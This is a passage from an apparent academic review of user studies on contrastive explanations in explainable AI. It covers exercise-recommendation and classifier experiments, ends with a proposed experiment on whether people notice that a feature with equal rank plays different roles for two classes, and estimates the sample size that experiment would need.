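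In the third part, participants decided for each of 30 houses whether to use the model's estimate or their own. Those who had seen intervals chose the model significantly more often than those who had seen no explanation, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. People generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves, so relying on the model was often sensible here. In the insulin experiment, however, the extra reliance did not produce significantly more correct decisions. Intervals may have reduced errors in the first part by leading people to stay close to the model's prediction.

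### Choosing from more than two options

The insulin, wine, mushroom and loan experiments all had two possible answers. In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, 628 people chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for a fictional person, so it mattered which foil an explanation used. The five conditions were no AI, an ordinary explanation of the AI's choice, and contrastive explanations with three different foils: a choice that a separate model predicted many people would make, an exercise picked at random, and the participant's own earlier choice.

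In one example, the AI recommends pilates for a 62-year-old woman who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The ordinary explanation is that pilates suits her fitness level, both her goals, and her preference for indoor group activities. If the foil is resistance training, which many people would choose, the explanation is that resistance training may build muscle better but pilates does more for flexibility. It leaves out her fitness level and preference for indoor group activities.

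Contrastive explanations with the predicted foil improved people's own skill at the task more than ordinary explanations did, without making their decisions less accurate. They also improved it more than contrastive explanations with a random foil, but this difference was only marginally significant. When the foil was the participant's own choice, learning and accuracy were similar, but participants felt less competent and less in control. The researchers measured only short-term learning.

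This is better evidence for contrastive explanations than preference ratings are, because it shows that people learned something. But a language model wrote all the explanations as ordinary prose, without rankings or rules with thresholds, so the study does not show which of the two conveys a contrast better.

*Let the CAT out of the bag* (2021) also used more than two classes. In its two studies, a total of 75 people used explanations of a text classifier to choose among four classes, or answered that they couldn't tell. The studies compared several contrastive methods with one another and did not include feature rankings.

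### The missing test of equal rankings

None of these experiments gave people matching feature rankings for two classes and tested whether they noticed that the model used a feature differently for each class. Most could not have done so, because a model that predicts prices has no classes to compare, and when a model gives probabilities for only two classes, the unsigned rankings always match.

A suitable experiment would use models with at least three classes whose workings the researchers know exactly. In every trial, one feature would have the same rank for the fact and the foil, but its role would vary:

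- It adds the same amount to both scores.
- It raises one score and lowers the other.
- It affects the two classes at different thresholds.
- It matters only in combination with another feature.

The first role is a control. Without it, participants could get every answer right by always saying that the model uses the feature differently for the two classes.

The researchers would randomly assign participants to see two unsigned rankings, two lists of signed attributions, one list of difference attributions, contrastive rules, or no explanation. Comparing the first two groups would show how much of the problem comes from leaving out signs. Comparing difference attributions with rules would show whether people benefit from thresholds and conditions once they have a contrast. All the explanations would have to be correct, so that errors in a surrogate are not mistaken for a weakness of the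 rule format. Another group could see rules from a real foil tree, which would show how much its errors matter.

For the bank with three loan tiers, participants might see that income ranks first for both a small and a large loan. They would then consider an applicant who earns 30 thousand euros and gets a small loan, and say whether income helps separate the two tiers, whether the applicant would need to earn more or less to get a large loan, and at what income the decision would change. They would also predict decisions for new applicants, some with incomes just above or below a threshold, and say how confident they are. People who are wrong but confident would be a greater concern than people who realise that the rankings don't contain the answer.

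Predictions alone would not show whether participants understood the rule. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) showed people simulated feature attributions, some deliberately incorrect, and asked them to predict an AI's decisions. Less correct attributions did not always make the predictions worse. More people could state the AI's rule when the attributions were fully correct, but some who predicted its decisions accurately still described the rule wrongly. A participant might similarly predict most loan decisions correctly without realising that income plays different roles for the two tiers.

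The experiment would also need more people than the insulin studies, which had about 15 in each group. If each person answered one yes-or-no question, detecting an increase from 50 to 65 percent correct would take about 170 people per group, assuming the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect. Asking each person several questions would reduce that number by an amount that depends on how similar a person's answers are to one another.
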